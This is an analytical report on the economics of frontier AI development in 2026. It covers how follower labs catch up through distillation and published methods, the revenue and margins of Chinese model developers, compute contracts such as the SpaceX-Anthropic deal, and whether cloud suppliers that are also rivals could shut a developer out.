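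Some people who build data centres don't think money is plentiful. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the cloud providers Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, said the main bottleneck was capital, not compute. These companies pay for the building and equipment before any rent comes in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. A developer that rents avoids this cost but still needs someone else to be able to pay it. The largest American cloud companies also have less spare cash. Rhodium reports that the combined free cash flow of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle fell from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026.

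For now, then, a firm with a good record or a rich parent can find both money and chips, though at a high price.

### How followers get close for less

A follower can skip much of the work that the leaders paid for. Developers publish some of their methods, and rumours and departing staff spread others. DeepSeek, for example, kept its costs down with a "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into parts and uses only a few of them for each token. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that public technical reports describe this method and the others behind DeepSeek's main savings. A follower can also study how a rival's model behaves to work out how the rival built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because researchers can stop spending money on the alternatives.

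These savings could be large. About a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 went to final training runs, so a follower that needed no experiments could in principle have reproduced its released models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on R&D compute. Li (2026) also suggests in *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* that leading Chinese models may cost about a tenth as much to train as their foreign rivals. The two figures may match by coincidence, since cheaper methods and smaller models also reduce the cost.

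Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a more direct form of copying. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic has described campaigns of this kind against Claude by Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax's was the largest, collecting more than 13 million exchanges.

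Collecting another model's answers can be very cheap. If MiniMax's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens of output, they came to 26 billion tokens. Anthropic's Fable costs $50 per million output tokens (Fortune, 2026), and even at that price the output would have cost only $1.3 million, less than 1% of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year. The follower still needs a capable model to start from and has to pay for the training itself. It also has to wait until the leader offers its model to customers, so distillation is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

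If followers do save on experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, which fits this prediction, but Z.ai's was close to OpenAI's. They considered the evidence inconclusive because it covered only three companies and had wide error ranges. They also note that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but give this little weight because the model could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

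The totals are more informative than the shares. Over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent about 3% as much on R&D compute as OpenAI, and Z.ai about 4%. Neither was at the frontier, but developers like them have stayed fairly close to it. Using an index that combines the results of many tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the start of 2026. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

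The gap for open-weight models seems to be similar. Developers of these models publish the trained numbers inside them, so anyone can download and run them. Many of the best are Chinese. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous of those capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Progress in other areas may be faster or slower.

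So it seems a firm can get within about seven months of the frontier for much less than it costs to lead. How much less is harder to estimate for 2026, because the spending figures for Z.ai and MiniMax end in 2025, before Chinese start-ups raised most of their money, and GLM-5.3 may have cost far more than its predecessors.

### Whether being close is good enough

Many customers already accept a model that is a few months behind. Fortune reported that in one week in July 2026, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The delivery company DoorDash gives "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi. An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95% of business queries, leaving perhaps 5% to OpenAI and Anthropic.

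But a large share of tokens can bring in very little money. A million output tokens from DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about $0.87, so a customer would have to use more than fifty times as many of them to spend as much as on Fable. Revenue is much less evenly spread than use:

| Developer | Annualized AI revenue, around September 2026 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion | about 65% |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | |
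| ByteDance | $4 billion | |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | about 26% (first half of 2026) |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion | |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion | about 45% (July 2026) |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion | about 18% (first half of 2026) |

The revenue figures come from an Epoch AI report, as summarised by 张 in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, and the margins come from 凤凰网. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover paid access to models and leave out much of their other income from AI.

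Chinese developers have many users but struggle to make money from them. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps had about 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025, but only 1.77 million of them paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. ChatGPT's share of paying users was no higher, at about 5%, but its subscriptions cost more. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20, while a Z.ai subscription costs about 79 yuan (roughly $12). Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that text models earn little within China and that growth now comes mainly from customers abroad.

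Selling access to an open-weight model is difficult because other companies can sell the same model. Z.ai offered GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price in late August 2026 and published its weights at the same time. A day later, 12 competitors were selling the model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them charging less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in twenty days, while total use rose by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, 张 writes. Companies that host Chinese open-weight models usually pay the developer nothing, according to 虎嗅网's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026).

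Some developers that publish their models' weights are now trying to collect a share of what other companies earn by selling access to them. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their annual revenue passes $20 million. Moonshot reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3. It is unclear whether courts will enforce the licence, because they may decide that copyright doesn't protect the weights. Amazon has agreed to share revenue from GLM-5.3 with Z.ai, but neither company has published the percentage.

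Custom systems for governments and businesses are more profitable, but each one takes a lot of work. They provided 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of 48.8%. Z.ai cut them to 13.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026 because delivering and maintaining them didn't get much cheaper as the business grew.

Alibaba and ByteDance can also earn money from AI indirectly, so for companies like these a model can be worth building even if selling access to it loses money. Alibaba publishes models that increase demand for its cloud business, where revenue from AI and computing services was $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 45% from a year earlier. ByteDance's video model Seedance makes short dramas cheap to produce, and the producers then pay to advertise them on ByteDance's app Douyin.

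Start-ups have no such second business, and their revenue doesn't cover their research. 虎嗅网 reports that MiniMax spent $2.50 on R&D for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Its gross profit could cover only about 18 cents of that $2.50, and investors covered the rest. They seem to expect much higher revenue later, since they valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annualized revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic.

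This is some evidence that being close to the frontier is not enough to succeed commercially, but it is not conclusive. Low prices in China and the decision to publish weights would reduce these firms' revenue even if their models were the best in the world. A closed model seven months behind the frontier, sold mainly to American businesses, might do much better.

Customers may also stay with the leaders because switching takes work. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model in which a company builds an application on an established developer's AI model before a rival developer arrives. The company gets better at adapting the AI model with use, and would lose that experience by switching. If this effect is strong, the established developer does best by charging little at first and earning the money back once the customer is reluctant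 to leave. If it is weak, the developer charges a high price from the start and accepts that the customer will go. Customers are harder to keep when their experience carries over to the rival's model. The paper doesn't measure how strong the effect is in practice. Some customers appear to switch easily, judging by OpenRouter's figures, but people who use a marketplace for comparing models are probably more willing to switch than most.

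Grogan argues that large-scale training gives the leaders no lasting protection. He notes that DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, and that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's main text-training stage than for GPT-4.5's. He expects the companies that build applications to displace those that train models. His paper dates from March 2026, and the leaders' revenue has grown sharply since then. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by September 2026. His cost comparison is also weak, because the $6 million leaves out earlier research, and OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose in the year it released GPT-5. He is right, though, that followers can cheaply match a level of ability that another company has already reached.

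### How recent entrants have fared

Meta had the money and the chips to return to the frontier. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but fell behind the leaders. Epoch AI reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then recruited top researchers with very large pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute". On Epoch AI's central estimates, Meta's frontier lab had only about a sixth less compute than Anthropic by the end of 2025.

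The new lab introduced Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta offered it through its own apps and as a paid service, and didn't publish the weights, as Xu and colleagues note. In May, Epoch AI still described Meta as "spending big to try to catch up". Meta had nearly as many chips as Anthropic, but that evidently hadn't been enough to catch up by then.

SpaceXAI also built enough computing capacity to compete, then rented a large part of it to Anthropic. Anthropic evidently expected to earn more from those chips than SpaceXAI did, which again suggests that chips alone don't bring in customers.

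New firms are still entering. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large Chinese companies from other parts of the technology industry that are developing their own models from scratch. It compares them to Apple, DoorDash and Epic Games. Like Meta, they can pay for this from their existing businesses. Moonshot and MiniMax have shown that a start-up can get near the frontier with investors' money, but they have not yet shown that customers will pay enough to keep it there.

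## How developers buy compute from their competitors

A developer that needs more compute than it owns often has to buy it from a competitor, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX own so many of the chips. The contract largely determines how much the developer depends on that competitor, by setting how long the deal lasts, who pays for idle chips, and who can end it.

### The main kinds of contract

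| Contract | Who owns the chips | Who pays if they sit idle | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Cloud provider | Provider | Either side, at almost any time |
| Reserved capacity | Provider | Developer, while the reservation lasts | Often either side, after a notice period |
| Multi-year purchase commitment | Provider | Developer, up to the promised minimum | Usually neither, unless the provider fails to deliver |
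| Chip lease | Leasing company | Developer | Usually neither |
| Dedicated data centre run by a third party | Developer or leasing company | Developer | Usually neither, for up to 20 years |

Hourly rental is the most flexible arrangement, but frontier developers can't rely on it because they need tens of thousands of linked chips for weeks at a time, and providers rarely keep that many free.

Reserving capacity costs less per hour than renting it on demand, but the developer pays for every hour, whether or not it uses the chips. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour on demand and $2 an hour if the developer reserves it for a year. The reservation saves money only if the developer uses the chip more than two-thirds of the time. Frontier developers usually do, since they can run experiments on chips that aren't needed to serve customers.

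A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a minimum amount of compute in future years. Many commitments are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for the capacity even if it goes unused. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion and Amazon $110 billion on such terms, with some exceptions, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Providers want these promises because they often borrow to buy chips and build data centres, and lenders look for a customer who has to pay.

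In a chip lease, the developer rents chips rather than a cloud service. Forkast describes a company set up to buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. If AI hardware loses 28% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the chips will be worth about 19% of their original price when the five-year lease ends. The rent therefore has to cover most of the cost of the chips, and Anthropic bears most of the risk that better chips will make these obsolete.

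### The SpaceX–Anthropic agreement

By spring 2026, Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the company's main services were working about 99.1% of the time, equivalent to almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Anthropic typically secures computing power 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but SpaceX could hand over a working data centre within a month.

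Anthropic and SpaceX signed the deal on 3 May 2026 and announced it three days later. Anthropic got all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and about 300 megawatts of capacity, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX's share-sale filing, which Willison quotes, gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while capacity was still arriving. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) takes the total in its title from the same filing. Anthropic planned to use the chips mainly to serve Claude subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

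Either company could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Musk accurately called it a 180-day lease, although the contract was for three years. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that neither side could give notice until about August, so the deal could end in early November at the soonest. Anthropic had therefore committed to paying less than $7.5 billion of the $45 billion.

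SpaceX described the deal in its filing as a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". It had already moved the training of its Grok models to Colossus 2, and it was about to sell shares to the public, so a large customer was useful. Anthropic also expressed interest in developing data centres in orbit with SpaceX, which SpaceX planned to fund with money from its share sale.

Musk also gave an ethical reason. He had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil" earlier in the year, but after spending time with the company's senior staff, he wrote that their efforts to make Claude good for humanity had impressed him. He compared renting out the chips to SpaceX's launches of competitors' satellites.

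Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the deal as a sign that Grok would not remain a frontier model, because a company trying to stay at the frontier wouldn't give up computing power. The evidence for his conclusion was weak in May. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents for its own use in mid-year, nearly as many as Anthropic had in total at the end of 2025.

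The night before the announcement, SpaceXAI told users that it would retire Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models in about two weeks. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) describes one customer who had just spent time and money moving to Grok 4.1 Fast. Willison wondered whether those models had been running on Colossus 1, but that is only a guess.

Musk also wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison points out that Musk would presumably decide what counts as harm. It is unclear whether the contract contains such a clause. When regulators asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements, SpaceX based its case for leaving them out on the 90-day exit clause. That clause probably gives SpaceX more power than a right to reclaim would, because SpaceX can use it without giving a reason. The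 right to reclaim would matter mainly in the early months, when neither side can give notice, or if SpaceX wanted the chips back in less than 90 days.

Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. This let SpaceX take the chips back if Grok needed them, and let Anthropic leave when cheaper capacity arrived. Anthropic paid a high price for this flexibility. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5 billion, about half of its compute spending, on short-term commitments, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. SpaceX's original fee would have come to $3.75 billion over those three months, so SpaceX probably received most of the $5 billion.

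New and amended deals between May and October raised the total for Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Anthropic expected to receive all the capacity by December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on.

The larger deal also binds both companies for longer. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that the two agreements now in place can end no earlier than early April and the end of May 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as early as possible, it would pay roughly $12 billion to $19 billion from December onwards. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and either company could cancel before most of it is spent.

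The new monthly fee is about two and a half times the old one. If the price per chip is the same, Anthropic is renting roughly 750,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of what the two Colossus sites held in mid-2026. Unless SpaceX has added many chips since then, Mollick's interpretation looks more plausible now than it did in May. In November, Musk said Anthropic wanted another 10 gigawatts (Seyfferth, 2026, *Musk*). That is about ten times the capacity of both sites, so SpaceX would have to build nearly all of it.

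### Other deals between competitors

SpaceX has a similar contract with Google, which agreed in June 2026 to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. After the end of 2026, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX had not supplied all the chips by the end of September, Google could have left the deal or taken fewer chips for a lower fee after a one-month grace period.

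Google seems to have badly needed the chips, given the price. Epoch AI put this capacity at about 280,000 H100-equivalents, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. It suggested that an hour's use of one H100-equivalent might cost Google less than a dollar on its own TPUs. Google may have been unable to add TPUs quickly enough, or had customers who wanted Nvidia chips.

SpaceX also rents compute to Reflection AI, an American start-up that will pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Once Anthropic has all the capacity it is renting, the three customers together will pay SpaceX about $4.2 billion a month, or $50 billion a year.

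Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft bind it much more tightly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report on a draft of Anthropic's share-sale filing. Anthropic had signed about $450 billion of cloud contracts to run over the next seven to ten years, most of which it couldn't cancel. They included $31 billion with Microsoft. These contracts give Anthropic cheaper compute than short-term deals do, but it has to pay even if demand for Claude falls.

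Some of the contracts are with cloud companies that don't build frontier models. Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay Nscale, a London-based data-centre company, $45 billion over six years for 460 megawatts of Nvidia chips in West Virginia (Kobie 2026, *Reports*). That is $625 million a month, half of SpaceX's original fee, for about 50% more power than Colossus 1 provides. The comparison somewhat exaggerates SpaceX's price, because its fee also covered part of Colossus 2. The Nscale site also won't open until late 2027, and much of SpaceX's fee was for getting the chips a year and a half sooner.

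Anthropic has also tried to rent from Meta. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic, Meta reportedly discussing $10B data center leasing deal* (2026) cites a New York Times report from July that the two companies were discussing a two-year deal worth $10 billion. Anthropic had proposed it in June and wanted the option to leave early. Meta could have used the income to recover some of its spending on data centres. The talks were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether they led to a contract. Parekh doesn't name Meta among Anthropic's largest suppliers in October, but a deal of this size could easily be among the smaller contracts that he groups together.

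OpenAI buys from its competitors on a similar scale. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing capacity, which made it easier for OpenAI to buy from others. Amazon announced a $38 billion, seven-year deal with OpenAI the following month, and the two companies signed another agreement in February 2026. OpenAI also rents from Google on undisclosed terms. Its other suppliers include Oracle and CoreWeave, which don't sell frontier models of their own.

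The main deals between competitors are as follows:

| Seller | Buyer | Size | Length | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Anthropic (May 2026) | nearly $45 billion | to May 2029 | either side, 90 days' notice from about August 2026 |
| SpaceX | Anthropic (as amended by October 2026) | up to $120.5 billion | through 2029 | either side, 90 days' notice from January and March 2027 |
| SpaceX | Google | $30.4 billion | October 2026 to June 2029 | either side, 90 days' notice after December 2026 |
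| Google | Anthropic | at least $121.3 billion | about 7 to 10 years | must pay regardless of use, with exceptions |
| Amazon | Anthropic | at least $110 billion | about 7 to 10 years | must pay regardless of use, with exceptions |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $31 billion | about 7 to 10 years | must pay regardless of use |
| Meta | Anthropic (talks only) | $10 billion | 2 years | Anthropic wanted an early exit |
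| Microsoft | OpenAI (October 2025) | $250 billion | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Amazon | OpenAI (November 2025) | $38 billion, before the later agreement | 7 years | undisclosed |

The contract lengths for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from Parekh's description of Anthropic's cloud contracts as a group, so any single contract may be shorter or longer.

### Why the totals for Anthropic's commitments differ

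In autumn 2026, news reports put Anthropic's future spending on compute at anything from $517 billion to $895 billion. The main reasons for the spread are that Anthropic kept signing contracts and that each report counted different things:

| Total | When published | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | September | deals signed since October 2025, for 14.8 gigawatts |
| $750 billion | 20 October, from a draft filing | $450 billion of cloud contracts, over $160 billion of TPU leases, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
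| $542 billion to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
| $630 billion | 27 October | seven contracts for cloud services and chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | all purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September |

The lowest total is The Information's own count, from *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. That count excludes one to two gigawatts that Anthropic had reserved earlier, according to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026).

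Much of the remaining disagreement comes from Anthropic's plans to buy more TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Anthropic estimated the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion but didn't list it as a firm commitment, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Forlini's range of $542 billion to $567 billion includes this estimate, and the $750 billion figure probably does too. The $895.4 billion figure leaves out a similar group of contracts without a fixed value, which Anthropic put at $150 billion to $175 billion by November. Adding those would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

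Without the capacity still under negotiation, the $750 billion falls to just over $600 billion, close to Tully's $630 billion. Tully's seven contracts are probably those with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and Broadcom, since their published amounts add up to about $622 billion. Anthropic can't cancel about $441 billion (70%) of the $630 billion.

If those are the right companies, about 60% of the money goes to the four that sell competing models. Another quarter pays for Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom, and about 14% goes to Nscale and Lambda.

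The $417 billion in Forlini's range is harder to explain. She dates these contracts to 31 December 2025, which can't be right, because Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic then had only $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. By the end of June 2026, these had grown to $265.6 billion and $321.4 billion, and Anthropic later added about $245 billion of further obligations. The June amounts and the later $245 billion add up to $832 billion, but they overlap, so the true total in October was probably lower.

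The $895.4 billion is the most complete figure, but Anthropic owes only $69.8 billion of it in the year after September 2026, and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Payments would therefore average about $105 billion a year until the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year after that. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026) also mentions an earlier draft with at least $518 billion of commitments to six partners over a shorter period, roughly a decade.

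Some of the $895.4 billion may never fall due. Radar Digital reports that $213.8 billion is in agreements that still depend on conditions or that a party already has the right to end. For example, a supplier may still need to secure a site, regulatory approval or a loan. That leaves about $682 billion of firmer commitments.

It is unclear how much of the SpaceX agreement these figures include. Anthropic could avoid about $12 billion in payments for June to September 2027 alone by giving notice, but only $4.3 billion of the conditional payments fall due in the year to September 2027. So the $895.4 billion either omits much of what Anthropic might pay SpaceX or counts it as firm.

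### Using several kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Its software assigns each job to a suitable chip across several cloud providers. According to Forlini, Anthropic says this software took years of investment to develop, lowers costs, and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. Converge Digest argues that Anthropic has freed its model development from any single bottleneck in chip supply.

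A problem at TSMC, which makes nearly all leading-edge chips, would affect all four kinds of chip Anthropic uses at once. If Anthropic fell out with a supplier, it could move its work only if the other suppliers had spare chips, and it would still owe the first one whatever minimum it had promised.

Being able to use several kinds of chip probably helps Anthropic most when it negotiates new contracts, because a supplier has less power to raise its price if Anthropic can plausibly buy from someone else. Anthropic has continued to add suppliers, and in 2026 it agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*. AMD and Nvidia also compete with Anthropic much less directly than Google and Amazon do.

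Adapting a model to another kind of chip takes work. SiliconANGLE expected Anthropic to prefer Meta's Nvidia servers to Meta's own AI chip, the MTIA, because adapting Claude to the MTIA would have taken a lot of effort. A smaller developer might not be able to afford this work for even one extra kind of chip.

### Anthropic Direct

Parekh writes that Anthropic has asked its large cloud partners for more capacity than they were willing to provide, and believes they increasingly see it as a competitor. Under Anthropic Direct, the company decides for itself how much capacity to build. It signs contracts for buildings and power early and chooses the chips later, so each building can use whichever kind is available when the building is ready.

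The programme grew out of the $50 billion data-centre plan of November 2025. Anthropic chose the data-centre company Fluidstack to build sites in Texas and New York, designed for Anthropic's workloads (Anthropic, 2025). The programme's first data centre opened in 2026. Investors have lent money for five sites, which will have a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts, according to Hutcheson. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks to Cement Control Over More Data Centers* reports that Anthropic is also in early talks to lease up to a gigawatt directly from a developer majority-owned by the investment firm Apollo.

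Anthropic Direct makes the company less dependent on its competitors in one way. A cloud provider can keep scarce chips for its own models, but a landlord with no models doesn't have that reason to turn Anthropic away. Anthropic's filing also lists the risk that a provider running its work may learn about its business and future needs.

But Anthropic still depends on Google for many of the chips. It leases Google's TPUs through Broadcom, and Google has agreed to support the data-centre loans if Fluidstack stops paying its rent. Google could therefore have considerable influence over Anthropic's computing power even in data centres outside Google's cloud business.

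Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that the programme also makes it rely on less experienced companies. Some of the firms building for it used to mine bitcoin, and Parekh reports that they have renegotiated leases and delayed delivery. Cipher, which is building a site in Texas for Fluidstack, agreed to pay the first $359 million of any cost overruns there. Delays are common across the industry. Parekh counts at least 47 large American data-centre projects that were blocked by opponents, withdrawn or delayed in 2026.

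Anthropic also takes on a risk that cloud providers would otherwise bear, because its contracts for buildings and power last much longer than its chips. Global Data Center Hub reports that some of these contracts run for 20 years, with payments that rise annually. Its chip leases last five years, so it may need four sets of chips for the same building. Some sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, and Anthropic has agreed to pay for the fuel, with no cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-centre company's payments for power.

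If demand for Claude fell, Anthropic might be able to rent its spare capacity to another developer, as SpaceX does. That would work well if only Anthropic had lost customers. In a wider slump, its competitors would probably be trying to rent out their spare chips too.

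## Whether a supplier that is also a rival and an investor can shut a developer out

Google sells computing power to Anthropic, competes with Claude through its Gemini models, and owns roughly 14% of Anthropic. It could in principle hurt Claude by withholding chips, but it would lose a large customer and damage its own investment. Amazon and Microsoft are in a similar position. It makes sense for such a supplier to shut a developer out only if the benefit to its own models outweighs its losses as a seller and investor, and if contracts and competition law allow it.

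### What counts as foreclosure

Foreclosure occurs when a supplier weakens a customer that is also its competitor by refusing to sell to it, charging it high prices or giving it poor service. It can be partial. A cloud provider could deliver a rival's chips late, give it older ones or fix its technical problems last. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) traces the theory to work by Salop and Scheffman in the 1980s on how a firm can profit from raising its rivals' costs without selling below cost itself. Later work by Ordover and colleagues found that this can be profitable even when the rival could do without the supplier.

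A developer that can't get chips may be facing a shortage that also affects the supplier's own researchers and its other customers. Google, for example, was probably short of chips when it agreed to rent some from SpaceX at a high price. If Google turned Anthropic away at the time, that would be weak evidence that it was shutting out a rival.

In foreclosure, a supplier profits because its rival is worse off. High prices may instead be hard bargaining, where the supplier still wants the sale and charges as much as the customer will pay. A supplier may also keep chips for its own models because it expects to earn more from them that way. This leaves the rival worse off, but the supplier would make the same choice even if the customer did not compete with it.

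A good test is whether the supplier would have treated the customer the same way if they didn't compete. If a cloud provider turned a rival away and then rented similar chips to a hospital chain for less, that would suggest it refused the rival because they compete. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because most cloud contracts are confidential.

Anthropic has had trouble getting enough capacity from the large cloud companies. They may be shutting out a rival, but there may also be a shortage, or they may be putting their own models first.

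### When shutting out a rival pays

A supplier can shut a developer out only if the developer can't replace the lost computing power in time and neither the supplier's contracts nor the law prohibits the cutoff. The supplier also has to gain enough business from the developer's setback to make up for the lost compute sales.

Refusing to sell pays when:

share of the rival's lost customers that the supplier wins × yearly profit on serving all of them > yearly profit lost on compute

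In an example with invented numbers, a developer pays a supplier $10 billion a year for compute, and the supplier makes $3 billion of profit on it. Without that compute, the developer would lose customers who spend $15 billion a year. The supplier's own AI products would win a fifth of those sales, or $3 billion. If 60 cents of each dollar is profit, the supplier would gain $1.8 billion but give up its $3 billion profit on compute, so refusing to supply the developer would leave it $1.2 billion a year worse off. To break even, it would have to win a third of the developer's lost sales.

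That assumes the chips then sit idle. In a shortage, the supplier could quickly rent them to someone else. If this recovered two-thirds of the lost profit, refusal would cost only $1 billion and the supplier would come out ahead. A chip shortage therefore makes foreclosure cheaper, as well as harder to detect. But refusal would fail again if the developer could replace most of the compute elsewhere, because it would then lose few customers:

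| Invented case | Profit gained per year | Profit lost per year | Result for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips sit idle | $1.8 billion | $3 billion | loses $1.2 billion |
| The supplier rents the chips to others | $1.8 billion | $1 billion | gains $0.8 billion |
| It rents them to others, but the developer replaces 80% of the compute | $0.36 billion | $1 billion | loses $0.64 billion |

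Market shares give a rough idea of where Claude's customers would go if they left. Besanson puts Anthropic's share of business use of language models at 32%, OpenAI's at 25% and Google's at 20%. If departing customers split among the other developers in proportion to those shares, about 37% would go to OpenAI and 29% to Google. In the invented example, 29% is not quite enough to make refusal profitable if the chips sit idle, but more than enough if the supplier can rent them out again.

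Amazon has less to gain. Its own models share the remaining 23% of the market with those of every other developer, so most of the customers would go to Google and OpenAI. Microsoft might gain indirectly, since it owns part of OpenAI.

All three cloud companies also earn money by selling Claude to their own customers. Sing Tao Daily's *Anthropic依賴三大巨頭* (2026) reports that they bring in 48% of Anthropic's revenue. 張's *AI新創 Anthropic 陷入雲端多角戀* (2026) explains that when Amazon's cloud business sells Claude, Anthropic pays for the computing and then gives Amazon half of the remaining gross profit. Anthropic expected its payments to cloud providers to reach $1.9 billion in 2026. A cloud company that crippled Claude would lose its share of this income, a loss the simple formula leaves out.

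### Whether Anthropic could replace a supplier in time

Anthropic typically arranges capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it would struggle to replace any large supplier quickly. SpaceX could leave soonest, because from early 2027 it needs to give only 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that SpaceX's capacity could disappear before its replacement arrives. At full delivery, SpaceX's capacity costs about $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay about $45.8 billion for all its firm longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. These figures overstate SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power because SpaceX's chips are expensive, but that share is clearly large.

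However, SpaceX seems unlikely to leave the deal to win Claude's customers, because its Grok models would have to attract enough of them to make up for $3.1 billion a month in lost rent. It is more likely to leave because it wants the chips for its own training or finds someone who will pay more for them.

Contracts give Anthropic some protection against Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel parts of the Microsoft agreement if the capacity never arrives. But if Anthropic used these rights, it would have to find chips elsewhere at short notice.

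The contracts also don't appear to require a supplier to sell more than it has already promised. If a cloud company wanted to hold Anthropic back, it could most safely do so by honouring its existing contracts and refusing new ones. That would hurt Anthropic because it is growing so fast, but a supplier with no spare chips would also refuse new contracts.

### A model of foreclosure through worse service

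Besanson's paper, published in April 2026, presents a mathematical model of a supplier that weakens its rivals by giving them worse service. The rivals are companies that build applications on the supplier's AI model, rather than developers that buy compute. The paper treats Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as suppliers that could do this. Anthropic, for example, sells access to Claude to makers of coding tools such as Cursor, and also sells a competing tool, Claude Code.

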